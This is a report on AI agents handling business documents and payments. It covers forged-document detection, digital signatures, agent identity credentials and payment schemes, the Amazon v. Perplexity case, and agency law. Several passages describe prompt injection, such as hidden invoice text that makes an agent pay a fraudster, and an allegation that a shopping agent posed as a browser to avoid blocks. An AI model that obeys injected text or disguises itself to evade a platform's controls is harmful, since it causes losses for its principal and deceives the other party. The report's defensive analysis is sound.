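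Some newer detectors reportedly do better on AI images in general. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 96% accuracy on images from GPT-Image-2, a recent OpenAI generator. But that test wasn't specifically about documents, and the detector that Fu and colleagues trained on documents scored 84% on documents from the same generator. A buyer should ask for results on the kind of document the agent will receive.

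Experienced people can't be relied on to spot forgeries either. A contributor to *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt*, an article from ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, says, "I've yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would genuinely fool me." That may be true, but the contributor could not count any fakes that went undetected. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested three people who had worked in lending. AI coding agents changed the names, addresses and identifiers in 47 real financial documents to create application packages for three fictitious borrowers. The reviewers knew they were in a study, but not that the files were forged.

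Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements (11%) identified a problem caused by the forgery. All 14 were about mismatched identifiers, such as two different account numbers in one statement. The reviewers also complained about cropped-looking transactions and odd backgrounds, but the genuine originals had the same features. When the mismatch was only between files, they noticed it in 5 of 78 judgements, and when there was no mismatch, they never found the forgery. Software can compare every identifier in a package in well under a second, so an agent should run this check before asking anyone to review the documents.

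Three reviewers are too few to represent a profession, and the study included no unaltered files. Ren also works for Scam.ai, which sells forgery detection, and co-wrote the studies of AI-made receipts and changed numbers. The company benefits from evidence that people and general-purpose models miss forgeries.

### Identity papers

Identity cards are harder to fake from scratch than receipts because their typefaces, field positions and backgrounds follow a fixed template. Vinogradov (2025) found in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that open-source image models could imitate a card's general appearance but not its structural and forensic details. The survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) also finds that AI edits still leave flaws in some parts of a card.

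Detectors miss many altered ID cards. For *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) printed invented cards, photographed them to imitate a remote KYC check, and then altered the images with AI tools. Leading detectors, set to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered cards, missed close to half of the altered ones.

Commercial products vary just as much. In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven on genuine Maryland and California ID cards and on fraudulent ones from its investigators' laboratory. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Microblink's product accepted 0.88% of the fakes and rejected 3.15% of the genuine cards, while Incode's accepted 13.79% of the fakes and rejected 0.6% of the genuine cards. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*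 reports that a third product rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and still accepted over 10% of fakes. Five of the seven did not meet the minimum security standard.

### Why most flagged documents are genuine

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 documents, of which 100 are forged. Its detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine documents. This assumed performance is better than most of the results above.

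| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged documents, or 15%, are forged, and the check misses another 10 forgeries. Genuine documents outnumber forged ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on genuine documents produces most of the flags.

When fakes are rare, a flagged document is less likely to be fake, but published tests don't show this effect because they contain so many fakes. Three quarters of the receipts in Zhang and colleagues' test were AI-made, and about 98% of the ones Claude flagged were fake. If only 1% of receipts were fake and Claude's error rates stayed the same, only about 12% of the flagged receipts would be fake.

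A flag should therefore lead to a further check rather than a refusal. An agent that automatically rejected flagged invoices would reject more than five genuine invoices for every forged one. If the further check is a £4 phone call, following up all 585 flags costs £2,340, or £26 for each forgery found. That is worth paying to check £900 invoices, but not £6 taxi receipts.

The agent shouldn't treat an unflagged document as verified either. In the pilot for their larger test, Fu and colleagues also set the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the best detector caught only 59% of AI-made documents. At that rate, it would miss 41 of the 100 forgeries.

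### Fabricated paper trails

Checking documents against one another works badly if one person made them all. In one of FATF's laundering scenarios, AI-made invoices form a whole "paper trail" for professional services. FATF adds that sanctions evaders might create suppliers that exist only on paper, with websites, product catalogues, shipping documents and emails between people who don't exist. Current AI tools can do everything in these scenarios. An agent that matches an invoice to a delivery note and an email thread has only one source if the same sender supplied all three.

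FATF also describes a case in which a comparison with an outside record worked. A financial institution noticed that a company's transactions were abnormal in volume, timing and amount, and asked for photographs of its premises. The institution's software found that the background of the shopfront and interior strongly resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer, and the institution concluded that the business was probably fictitious. FATF doesn't say that the company had reused the same photograph, or that AI had made it.

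The photograph might have passed inspection by itself, but the institution detected the fake by comparing it with an archive of earlier ones. A small company doesn't have such an archive. An operator that handles documents for thousands of companies could build one, if its contracts and data protection law allow it.

### Checking a signed document step by step

A digital signature lets an agent test who issued a file without judging its appearance. The issuer's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and changing a single digit in the file makes the check fail. A certificate from a specialist provider states whose public key it is. EU law calls an organisation's digital signature an electronic seal. If the seal meets the law's highest standard, "qualified", courts presume that the data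 is intact and came from the organisation named.

Suppose a new Dutch supplier emails an extract from the company register to show who its directors are, and the extract has an electronic seal. The agent should check it in this order:

1. **The signature.** Software confirms that the fingerprint matches and that the seal covers the whole file. Someone may have added a page after the register sealed it, in which case only the earlier version counts.
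2. **The certificate.** Anyone can create a certificate in any name, so the software must trace this one to a provider it already has reason to trust. Each EU country publishes a trusted list of supervised providers, and the European Commission publishes an index of these lists. The US has no equivalent government list for business documents, and PDF software relies largely on lists that software companies maintain.
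3. **The issuer's authority.** The certificate must name the body that keeps the register. A perfect seal from a consultancy proves only that the consultancy made the file. On a contract, a valid signature can identify an employee without showing that the employee may commit the company.
4. **Revocation.** If someone steals an issuer's key, the provider cancels the certificate. The software asks the provider whether that has happened and, if so, when. If the provider doesn't answer, the result is "unknown" and the agent should try again later.
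5. **The date.** The signer's computer can show any date its owner chooses, so the agent should look for a timestamp from an independent service. It can show that the register sealed the file before the certificate expired or the provider cancelled it. It also helps to show how old the information is. An extract from March can pass every other step and still name a director who left in June, so the agent should look up the current entry.

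Ordinary software should do every check except interpreting the issuer's authority, and even for that, a list of accepted issuers is safer than a model's judgement. A forger can print a green tick and the words "signature valid" on a page, and a language model that only reads the page may accept them as proof. A scanned handwritten signature or a picture of a company stamp is no better as evidence.

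### How widely businesses use verifiable documents

Contracts are often signed electronically. Platforms such as DocuSign usually seal the finished file with the platform's own certificate. The seal shows that nobody has changed the file since, but the only evidence of who signed may be that they had access to an email account. Invoices from small suppliers rarely have such a seal.

Identity wallets could replace photographs of passports. A wallet is an app that holds verifiable credentials, which are statements digitally signed by an issuer, such as a person's name and date of birth. The holder can share one fact without the rest, and the app proves that it holds a key tied to the credential, so a stolen copy of the credential is useless without the key. Every EU country must offer its residents a wallet by late December 2026, and banks will have to accept them about a year later. Few people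 have used one for a business transaction. Companies can get a digitally signed version of the legal entity identifier, but it is much rarer than the ordinary identifier.

Structured electronic invoices have spread faster because governments want them for tax collection. Each invoice is a data file that passes between accounting systems, with the amount and account number in fixed fields. Italy has required them for most domestic trade between businesses since 2019 and routes them through a tax authority system that checks each one before delivery. Belgium and Poland introduced requirements in early 2026, and France began in September. Britain plans to start in 2029, while the US has no general requirement.

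These networks make it much harder to impersonate a supplier, because a fraudster who has broken into an email account can't send invoices through them. They don't show that the goods arrived. An intruder in the supplier's accounting system could still change the account number, so a new number needs to be confirmed by phone even when the invoice arrives through the network.

For images, an agent can check content provenance records. The main standard, C2PA, attaches signed information to a file about the camera or software that made it and any later edits. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* reports that OpenAI adds these records to GPT-4o's images but that people can remove them. A screenshot usually removes them. A record that names an AI generator is therefore good evidence that a supposed photograph of a receipt is fake, but a missing record is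 almost no evidence either way.

Some trade documents pose a further problem because they are worth money. Whoever holds the original of a negotiable bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for a cargo, can claim the goods. A PDF can't serve as the original because every copy is identical, so a seller could pledge the same cargo to two banks. The UN's 2017 Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records gives an electronic document the same legal effect as paper if a reliable system identifies one authoritative record, keeps it intact and establishes who controls it. An agent that pays against an electronic bill should query that system and ignore any PDF exported from it.

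Singapore and France have based laws on the model law, and Britain's Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 takes a similar approach. But the shipping industry estimated in 2024 that only about 5% of bills of lading were electronic. Nine large container lines have promised to reach 100% by 2030. Even then, the record will show who can claim a container but not what is inside it.

### Papers with no signature

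Most of the documents an agent receives will have none of this for some years, so the agent will have to check the facts against a source the sender doesn't control. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) suggests matching the check to the decision. Accounts staff can compare a screenshot of a transfer with the ledger, lawyers can compare an image of a contract with the executed version, and someone who receives an official notice can confirm it with the institution that supposedly sent it.

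The small company's agent already compares each bill with an order, and it should also match the bill to a delivery record that the company's own staff made. When a customer offers bank statements as proof of income, British and European lenders can ask the customer for permission to read the account data directly from the bank instead of relying on a PDF.

Sometimes there is no independent record to check, for example when a small foreign supplier says it has changed its name. The agent can still inspect the document, but it should record the result as "no fault found" rather than "genuine", so that nobody later overestimates how much was checked. It can reasonably accept an unverified receipt for a £6 taxi ride. If an unverified document changes who gets paid or who may give the agent orders, as the forged board minutes did in the newsroom, the agent should hold it until a person has confirmed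 it with the issuer.

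## How can an agent prove whom it acts for?

An agent can prove whom it acts for by presenting digitally signed statements that a seller or bank can check without trusting the agent. The statements must identify the agent and its principal, and show what the principal allows the agent to do and whether that permission is still valid. The technology exists, but sellers and banks have not settled on a standard, and most agents currently provide no such proof. Many fill in a shop's ordinary web pages as a person would, so the shop may not know that an agent sent the order.

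An agent that logs in with its owner's password looks the same as its owner, and the owner can end its access only by changing the password. A better method would let a shop verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*).

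### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the small company wants its agent to buy printer toner for no more than £200 by Friday. Few purchases work this way yet, but every step uses existing technology.

1. **The bank vouches for the owner.** The bank verified the owner's identity when the company opened its account. It now issues a signed credential with the owner's name, role in the company and public key. The matching private key stays on the owner's phone.
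2. **The agent gets its own key.** The operator's software creates a second pair of keys. The private one belongs in a signing service that the AI model can use but not read, because someone might trick the model into revealing it.
3. **The owner signs a mandate.** A mandate is a signed, machine-readable statement of what the agent may do. This one contains the agent's public key, a cap of £200, a purpose (toner) and an expiry time of 6 pm on Friday. The owner approves it with a fingerprint, and the phone signs it.
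4. **The agent signs its order.** It finds toner for £164 and signs the seller's name, the item, the price, the time and a random number that the seller will accept only once. Without that number, someone who copied the order could submit it again.
5. **The seller checks the order.** Its software follows the signatures from the order to the mandate and from the mandate to the bank's credential, much as it would for a signed document. It compares the order with the cap, purpose and expiry time, then asks the bank whether the owner has revoked the mandate.
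6. **Both sides keep a record.** They store the order, the mandate and the results of the checks under one transaction number.

Ordinary software should do the checking in step 5. Gordon cites an April note in which the International Monetary Fund pointed out that an AI agent can give different answers to the same prompt, while a payment system has to give the same answer every time.

On its own, the £200 cap doesn't limit the agent's total spending. The agent could show the same mandate to ten sellers and spend £1,640, and each seller would see a valid order for £164. To prevent this, the bank or card network has to keep a running total, or the mandate has to name one seller.

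The purpose is harder still to enforce. Software can compare a product code with a list, but it can't easily decide whether a "printer care plan" counts as toner. South and colleagues recommend fixed rules to limit what the agent can reach, such as particular accounts or websites, with limits in ordinary language as a supplement. They suggest that a language model could translate the owner's instructions into fixed rules, for the owner to review before they take effect. They leave testing how reliably models do this to later work.

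*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system in which agents carried out KYC checks for a consumer credit product. The system logged the agents' actions, but the firm couldn't trace them to individual applicants' cases. The agents also used accounts with far wider permissions than their tasks needed, because the firm's access controls were designed for human employees with defined jobs. A narrow mandate would have limited the agents' access only if the firm's systems enforced it.

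### Proposals for identifying agents and their principals

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Two sessions with the same assistant can behave differently because their users gave different instructions, or because an attacker hijacked one of them. The ID would combine a unique identifier with information such as the operator's name, safety certifications and past incidents. Chan and colleagues compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance history.

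Ordinary web encryption prevents an attacker from altering an ID on its way to the seller, and a trusted issuer can prevent forgeries in its name by signing its IDs. An attacker could still attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To stop this, something must tie the ID to each message the agent sends, which is why the agent in the toner example signs its order. Even a valid ID doesn't have to name the principal. Chan and colleagues suggest that including the user's identity may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

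South and colleagues' proposal also covers the principal and the permission. It builds on OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets people give a calendar app access to their airline bookings without sharing a password, and on OpenID Connect, which adds information about the user's identity. The user logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there. The provider issues a signed token that identifies the user, and another token describes the agent. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both tokens and can include limits, an expiry time and an address where others can check whether it has been revoked.

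A delegation proves only as much about the principal as the identity provider knows. South and colleagues allow it to be based on anything from an email account to a stronger digital identity. An email account may be enough for a restaurant booking, but it is weak evidence of who is paying a £20,000 invoice.

A company also needs to show that the person who signed the mandate may act for it. The verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI), the signed version of the company code, is meant to show this. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation authorises issuers, which verify a company and give it a credential. The company can then have credentials issued to named people for their roles, such as chief executive or purchasing manager. A seller can trace these credentials from the person back to the foundation. The vLEI doesn't describe the agent or its spending limits, so the company would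 still need a mandate.

Standards bodies are working on the remaining gaps:

- **NIST**, the US standards institute, published a concept paper in February 2026 on applying existing identity standards to agents inside organisations. It proposed a demonstration project and set no requirements.
- **The OpenID Foundation** maintains OpenID Connect. A report for the foundation by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, lists open problems, including "consent fatigue" among users and agents that act for several people at once.
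- **The FIDO Alliance** is the industry group behind passkeys, which let people sign in with a key on their own device. The same technology suits the fingerprint approval in step 3, and the alliance's members have been working on signed credentials for payments.

Proving whom an agent acts for is harder when agents hand work to other agents. The company's agent might hire a price-comparison agent, which hires another to arrange delivery. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main technical standards body, would keep the user's original intent attached at each step while restricting what the next agent may do. If the user allowed the first agent to spend £200, the second might get £50 and the third £10. According to another draft, Sweeney's *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (2026), the necessary extensions to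 OAuth already exist, but no current specification combines them into one framework for agents. Anyone can submit such drafts, and neither is a standard.

### The payment schemes

Payment companies have built schemes of their own, which concentrate on different parts of the toner purchase.

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa approves agents and lists their public keys in a directory. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website. The signature covers the shop's address and whether the agent is browsing or paying, and it expires within minutes. A shop that checks the signature learns that Visa has approved the agent, but not necessarily that the cardholder wanted that particular item.

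Mastercard Agent Pay uses a card token, which substitutes for the card number. Mastercard registers the agent, the cardholder's bank verifies the cardholder, and the token then works only for that agent and within set limits. The bank can therefore recognise the agent's payments and cancel the token without cancelling the card.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closest to the mandate in the toner example. In its original version, a shopper who is present signs the final basket, which the shop has also signed. A shopper who will be absent signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline. The small company would need to sign conditions in advance, which leaves more to the agent's judgement.

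In x402, a stablecoin payment protocol, a website answers an agent's request with a price and payment instructions. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request. The signature proves that the agent controls the wallet, but not who owns the wallet or whether the owner approved the purchase.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, sets up registries for agents' identities, reputations and test results, and leaves payments to other protocols. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats it as a registry of agents, which fits the proposal better than Mao and colleagues' description of it as an interface for agents that control tokens, with spending limits and revocation. Anyone with a wallet can register an agent, so an entry shows that the same key holder has used that identity over time, but not who the key holder is. Good reviews in the registry are also weak evidence,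 because one person can create a hundred wallets and use them to praise the same agent.

| Scheme | Who verifies the human | What carries a signature | Who can revoke | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The card's issuer | The agent's requests to the shop | Visa for the agent; the issuer for the card | Live, including a November 2026 pilot for invoices |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The card's issuer | The payment, through a token tied to the agent | The cardholder, the issuer or Mastercard | Live; agents' share of card payments is still very small |
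| Google's AP2 | The shopper's wallet or payment provider | The shopper's mandate and the shop's basket | The provider; mandates also expire | A proposal with no widely adopted implementation in early 2026 |
| x402 | Nobody | The stablecoin payment | The wallet's owner, until the payment settles | Early deployment, mainly for data and computing |
| ERC-8004 | Nobody | The agent's entry in the registry | The owner of the entry | A draft with limited deployment in early 2026 |

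The assessments of AP2, x402 and ERC-8004 as of early 2026 come from Mao and colleagues. They judged the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, to be the most mature of the protocols they surveyed. It lets an agent set aside a fixed sum and then sign small payments from it, so the deposit caps the total.

A business may need several of these schemes at once. An agent could carry an AP2 mandate, identify itself to the shop through Visa's protocol and pay with a card token. Gordon reports that on 6 September Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced work on letting card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise one another's trusted agents. They are working through a platform that Singapore's central bank convened.

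### The November 2026 pilots

Two pilots reported in November tested agent credentials in business payments. Both are in Daly (2026), *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*.

Visa ran a live pilot with BILL, whose software pays companies' bills, and Billtrust, whose software collects payments for suppliers. When a buyer's agent starts to pay an approved invoice, Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to authenticate the agent, and BILL then completes the payment. This is close to what the small company needs, but because the buyer has already approved the invoices, the pilot doesn't test whether an agent can recognise a false one.

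In the other pilot, an agent for the South Korean card issuer Hyundai Card could request currency trades to keep enough euros in a Frankfurt account with Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. An agent at Kinexys checked the Hyundai agent's identity and authority, compared each request with a mandate Hyundai Card had signed in advance, and then made the trade, referred it to a person or refused it. The partners have completed the first phase, which involved one agent on each side, and later phases will connect one agent to many.

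Daly gives no transaction volumes, error rates or fraud losses for either pilot. The pilots show that companies that already know each other can exchange agent credentials, but there is no evidence yet from them that the credentials reduce fraud or work between companies with no prior relationship.

Legitimate agents could benefit from such credentials. Lev Brodsky of FinteqHub, a payments technology company, told Daly that fraud filters built to stop automated attacks now hinder legitimate agents. Brodsky expects agents to remain limited to payments that a human has approved in advance until payment systems can recognise agents.

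### Is Know Your Agent a legal standard?

Companies divide up Know Your Agent (KYA) checks in different ways, but a typical version has five parts:

1. Verify the person or company that developed the agent.
2. Confirm that the agent is running the approved code.
3. Record what the principal has allowed it to do.
4. Issue a credential that links the agent to its developer and principal.
5. Keep checking the credential and the agent's behaviour.

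KYA is not a legal standard, although some trade websites call it one. No law in the US, the UK or the EU requires a firm to complete these five steps, and completing them doesn't exempt a firm from any KYC duty. The FCA has asked about agents' identity and authority, which KYA also addresses, but it doesn't prescribe this framework.

The second part is also less useful than it sounds, because an agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions and the documents it reads as well as its code. An attacker can hide text in an invoice that changes the agent's decision without changing the approved code.

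### Would agent credentials satisfy KYC rules?

An agent's ID can't satisfy KYC rules by itself, because it identifies the software, not the principal, who is the customer. A mandate shows what the principal allows but not who owns the company or where its money comes from. According to Gong, before an agent can act as a counterparty in regulated finance, someone must open an account, pass KYC and AML checks and settle who is liable. On a blockchain, software can start trading as soon as it has a wallet, so Gong expects decentralised finance to be the first testing ground.

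Some of the credentials could still help a bank meet its duties. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation lets firms verify a customer through suitably secure electronic identification, so the owner's identity credential may count as evidence. British and EU firms can sometimes rely on another regulated firm's checks, but they remain responsible if those checks were inadequate. A signed mandate could also help firms meet the British and EU duty to confirm that a representative has authority.

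The mandate may be most useful for monitoring. A bank with a copy knows the agent's exact limits and doesn't have to rely on the customer's description.

### Stolen keys and deceived agents

A thief who copies an agent's private key can sign orders that pass every check. Tight limits contain the damage. Under the toner mandate, the thief can spend at most £200, and only until Friday, if the bank enforces the total. But an operator that holds the keys for 10,000 such mandates has £2 million at risk in one place.

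Revocation can come too late to prevent theft. If a seller updates its list of revoked mandates once an hour, a thief can keep using a mandate for up to an hour after the owner cancels it, and software can spend £200 in seconds. For small purchases, a mandate that expires the same day is probably safer than one that lasts a year unless someone revokes it.

Credentials also don't make an agent harder to deceive. Suppose a fake shop offers toner for £199. The agent's key is genuine, the owner signed the mandate, and the order is within the mandate's limits, so the bank pays even though the shop will never deliver the toner.

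South and colleagues reply that limits still matter when a model has been tricked, because they restrict what it can do next. They are right, but the protection depends on the type of limit. A mandate that names three approved sellers would block a purchase from the fake shop, while one that gives only a price and a purpose would not. To get that protection, the owner has to give up some of the agent's freedom to shop around.

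### Privacy, gatekeepers and vendors

If an agent shows the same ID to a pharmacy, a bookshop and a clinic, anyone who obtains their records can link the purchases. If sellers ask a central identity provider to verify a credential, the provider also learns where the agent's user is shopping.

South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials as a partial answer. These let a person or agent disclose only the facts a seller needs, and the seller can often check them without contacting a central provider. Revoking credentials at scale still needs more work. Using a different identifier for each shop would also make purchases harder to link. The principal can't be anonymous to everyone, though, because a bank needs a customer's name to screen them against a sanctions list. A reasonable compromise is for the bank to know the name and the toner seller to learn only that a verified customer has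 authorised the purchase. Chan and colleagues warn that once someone has a user's identity, it is hard to stop them from passing it on.

Card networks could become gatekeepers. If shops accept only agents in Visa's directory, Visa in effect decides which developers can compete, and a small developer may have to satisfy Mastercard and the largest shops separately. The networks can fairly answer that somebody has to remove fraudulent agents and that they already police fraud on their own cards. They are working on recognising one another's agents, which would reduce duplication but wouldn't help a developer that none of them has approved.

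Chan and colleagues offer a better safeguard, which is to keep services open to agents without IDs. A payment service could limit how fast such agents make requests instead of excluding them. They cite HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, as a precedent for voluntary adoption. It became normal without central enforcement because browsers, search engines and others promoted it.

Identity companies have a commercial interest in KYA. In PYMNTS's *Trulioo Says the Next Evolution of KYC Is KYA*, Zac Cohen, Trulioo's chief product officer, presents KYA as an extension of the checks on people and businesses that Trulioo already sells. He also concedes that liability for agents' mistakes is "the big sticking point". Researchers at universities and non-profit institutes have made similar proposals, and the commercial interest doesn't make the idea wrong. But a business should ask which of its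 past losses a credential would have prevented. In the false invoice case, nobody doubted the identity of the company's agent, and KYA checks on the agent would not have caught the problem, which was the fraudster's bank account.

### Must a shopping agent identify itself?

American courts have not decided whether an agent has to tell a shop that it is an agent. The leading case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" (a line of text that browsers send to websites) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon alleges that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, according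 to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026), Amazon objected that Perplexity sent sensitive data to its own servers and failed to disclose when its assistant was shopping. Perplexity replied that Amazon cared more about showing shoppers advertisements than about security. FindLaw reports that Amazon disputed this and said it was concerned about a worse shopping experience.

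On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained. The appeals court suspended that order during the appeal, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order. The anti-hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The technical basis for this, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, is that Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page but never contact Amazon's servers. The court also said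 that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

The ruling does not give agents a general right to shop unannounced. The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents, and Ropes & Gray points out that an agent might be treated differently if its operator's servers contact the shop directly. Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn pages was probably not hacking, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

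The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case is back in the district court, which has not yet decided the new claims.

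The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Meta's assistant Muse, which later became the busiest agent on Forter's network. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which it keeps in secure storage. Shoppers who send Muse to Amazon now see a warning that using an unauthorised agent breaches the terms they agreed to. A company that lets an agent shop through its account should therefore read the shop's terms first, because its account is at risk.

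The user-agent string that Perplexity refused to use would have been weak proof, because any program can copy another program's string. A signed credential would prevent that impersonation, but it would also make an honest agent easier to block. Developers are unlikely to adopt signed credentials voluntarily unless shops treat agents that identify themselves at least as well as agents that don't.

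## Who is bound, and who bears the loss, when an agent is deceived?

Someone who deceives an AI agent can leave its principal with an unwanted contract, a lost payment or both. Contract law determines whether the principal is bound, and it treats an agent's mistakes much like a careless employee's. Whether the principal gets its money back depends on payment law, which varies by country and by whether the payer is a consumer or a business. The drafters of those rules assumed that a person decides to pay.

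If a small company's agent obeys hidden text in an invoice and pays £900 into a fraudster's account, the company owes the fraudster nothing, because nobody can enforce a contract they obtained by fraud. But the company hasn't paid its real supplier, who can usually still demand the £900.

American courts have sometimes divided such losses. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker took over a car dealer's email account, and another dealer sent the hacker about $736,000 meant to pay for 20 vehicles. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the case back to the trial court to decide which dealer was in a better position to prevent the fraud.

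### When does an agent's acceptance bind its principal?

In the law of agency, an agent is a person whom a principal has authorised to act for it. Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do. Apparent authority is what the principal's own words or conduct lead the other side to reasonably believe it has allowed. Suppose a company tells its purchasing manager to spend no more than £5,000, and the manager signs a £7,000 order. The manager had no actual authority to sign it, but the order probably binds the company if the supplier didn't know about the limit, because purchasing managers often sign such orders.

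An AI agent isn't a person, so it can't be an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. Taken literally, this is harsher on principals than ordinary agency law, because a tool has no authority to exceed and everything it does is therefore its user's act.

The difference matters when the seller can see the agent's limits. Suppose a mandate allows £200 for toner and the agent orders £900 of it. Under the authority rules, the seller can't claim that the agent appeared to have authority to spend £900. Under the strict tool theory, the seller could argue that the principal placed the order. Applying the authority rules by analogy seems better, because it gives principals a reason to publish limits and sellers a reason to read them. FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* reports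 that Meta and the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards, an industry group, have proposed something similar in a white paper on how principal-agent law applies to payments. Fenwick considers it an open question how American courts will apply agency law to AI.

Companies have had little success in denying responsibility for their software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger to whom the chatbot had given wrong advice about fares. The paper also cites *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which an American court let a claim proceed on the theory that a company selling AI screening tools was the agent of the employers that used them. That case concerned hiring, but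 a principal could similarly argue that its operator is its legal agent and owes it a duty of care.

### Electronic agents and errors

American legislation has covered contracts made by software since 1999. Every state except New York, which has its own law, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without an individual reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or saw the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises these contracts, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it doesn't define when an action is attributable to someone.

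UETA's rules on errors protect principals less than they might expect. If a person orders 100 cartridges instead of 10 on an automated page that offers no chance to correct the mistake, they can cancel, provided they notify the seller promptly, return what they received and haven't benefited from it. But a company whose own machine makes the same mistake can't use this rule, because it covers only individuals who make a mistake while dealing with a machine.

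That company could use another UETA rule if it had agreed on an error-checking procedure with the supplier. Suppose the supplier promised to query any order ten times the usual size but didn't query this one. The company can cancel the order if a query would have exposed the error. Otherwise it must rely on the general law of mistake, which helps mainly when the other side knew or had reason to know that something was wrong.

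The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) takes a similar approach for countries that choose to enact it. The parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they don't, the law attributes an action to the person who used the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action the user couldn't reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A seller who hides text that makes an agent order 1,000 cartridges therefore couldn't rely on the order. An honest seller who receives the same order might be able to, depending on how odd it looks.

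Consumers may also be able to cancel under ordinary consumer law, which in Britain gives them 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. The UK's competition authority confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies to purchases through agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

### What does a company know when only its software has read the document?

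Suppose a supplier emails new payment terms to a company, and only the company's agent reads them. Under UETA, the company receives the email once it reaches the system the company uses for such messages, even if no individual is aware of it, so the company can't avoid a notice by having software handle its inbox.

It is harder to establish that an organisation knew about a notice than that it received one. The Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted for business transactions, treats an organisation as having notice of what the individual handling the transaction would have learned if the organisation had reasonable routines for passing on information. An organisation probably lacks such routines if its agent files away important notices without telling anyone.

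Some rules, however, require actual knowledge. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied one of them to an invoice fraud. In *Studco v. 1st Advantage*, a building products company received false bank details for its steel supplier and sent about $559,000 to an individual's account at a credit union. The credit union's software flagged the mismatched names, but it produced so many warnings that staff didn't review them. The court held that the credit union was not liable because it lacked actual knowledge of the mismatch.

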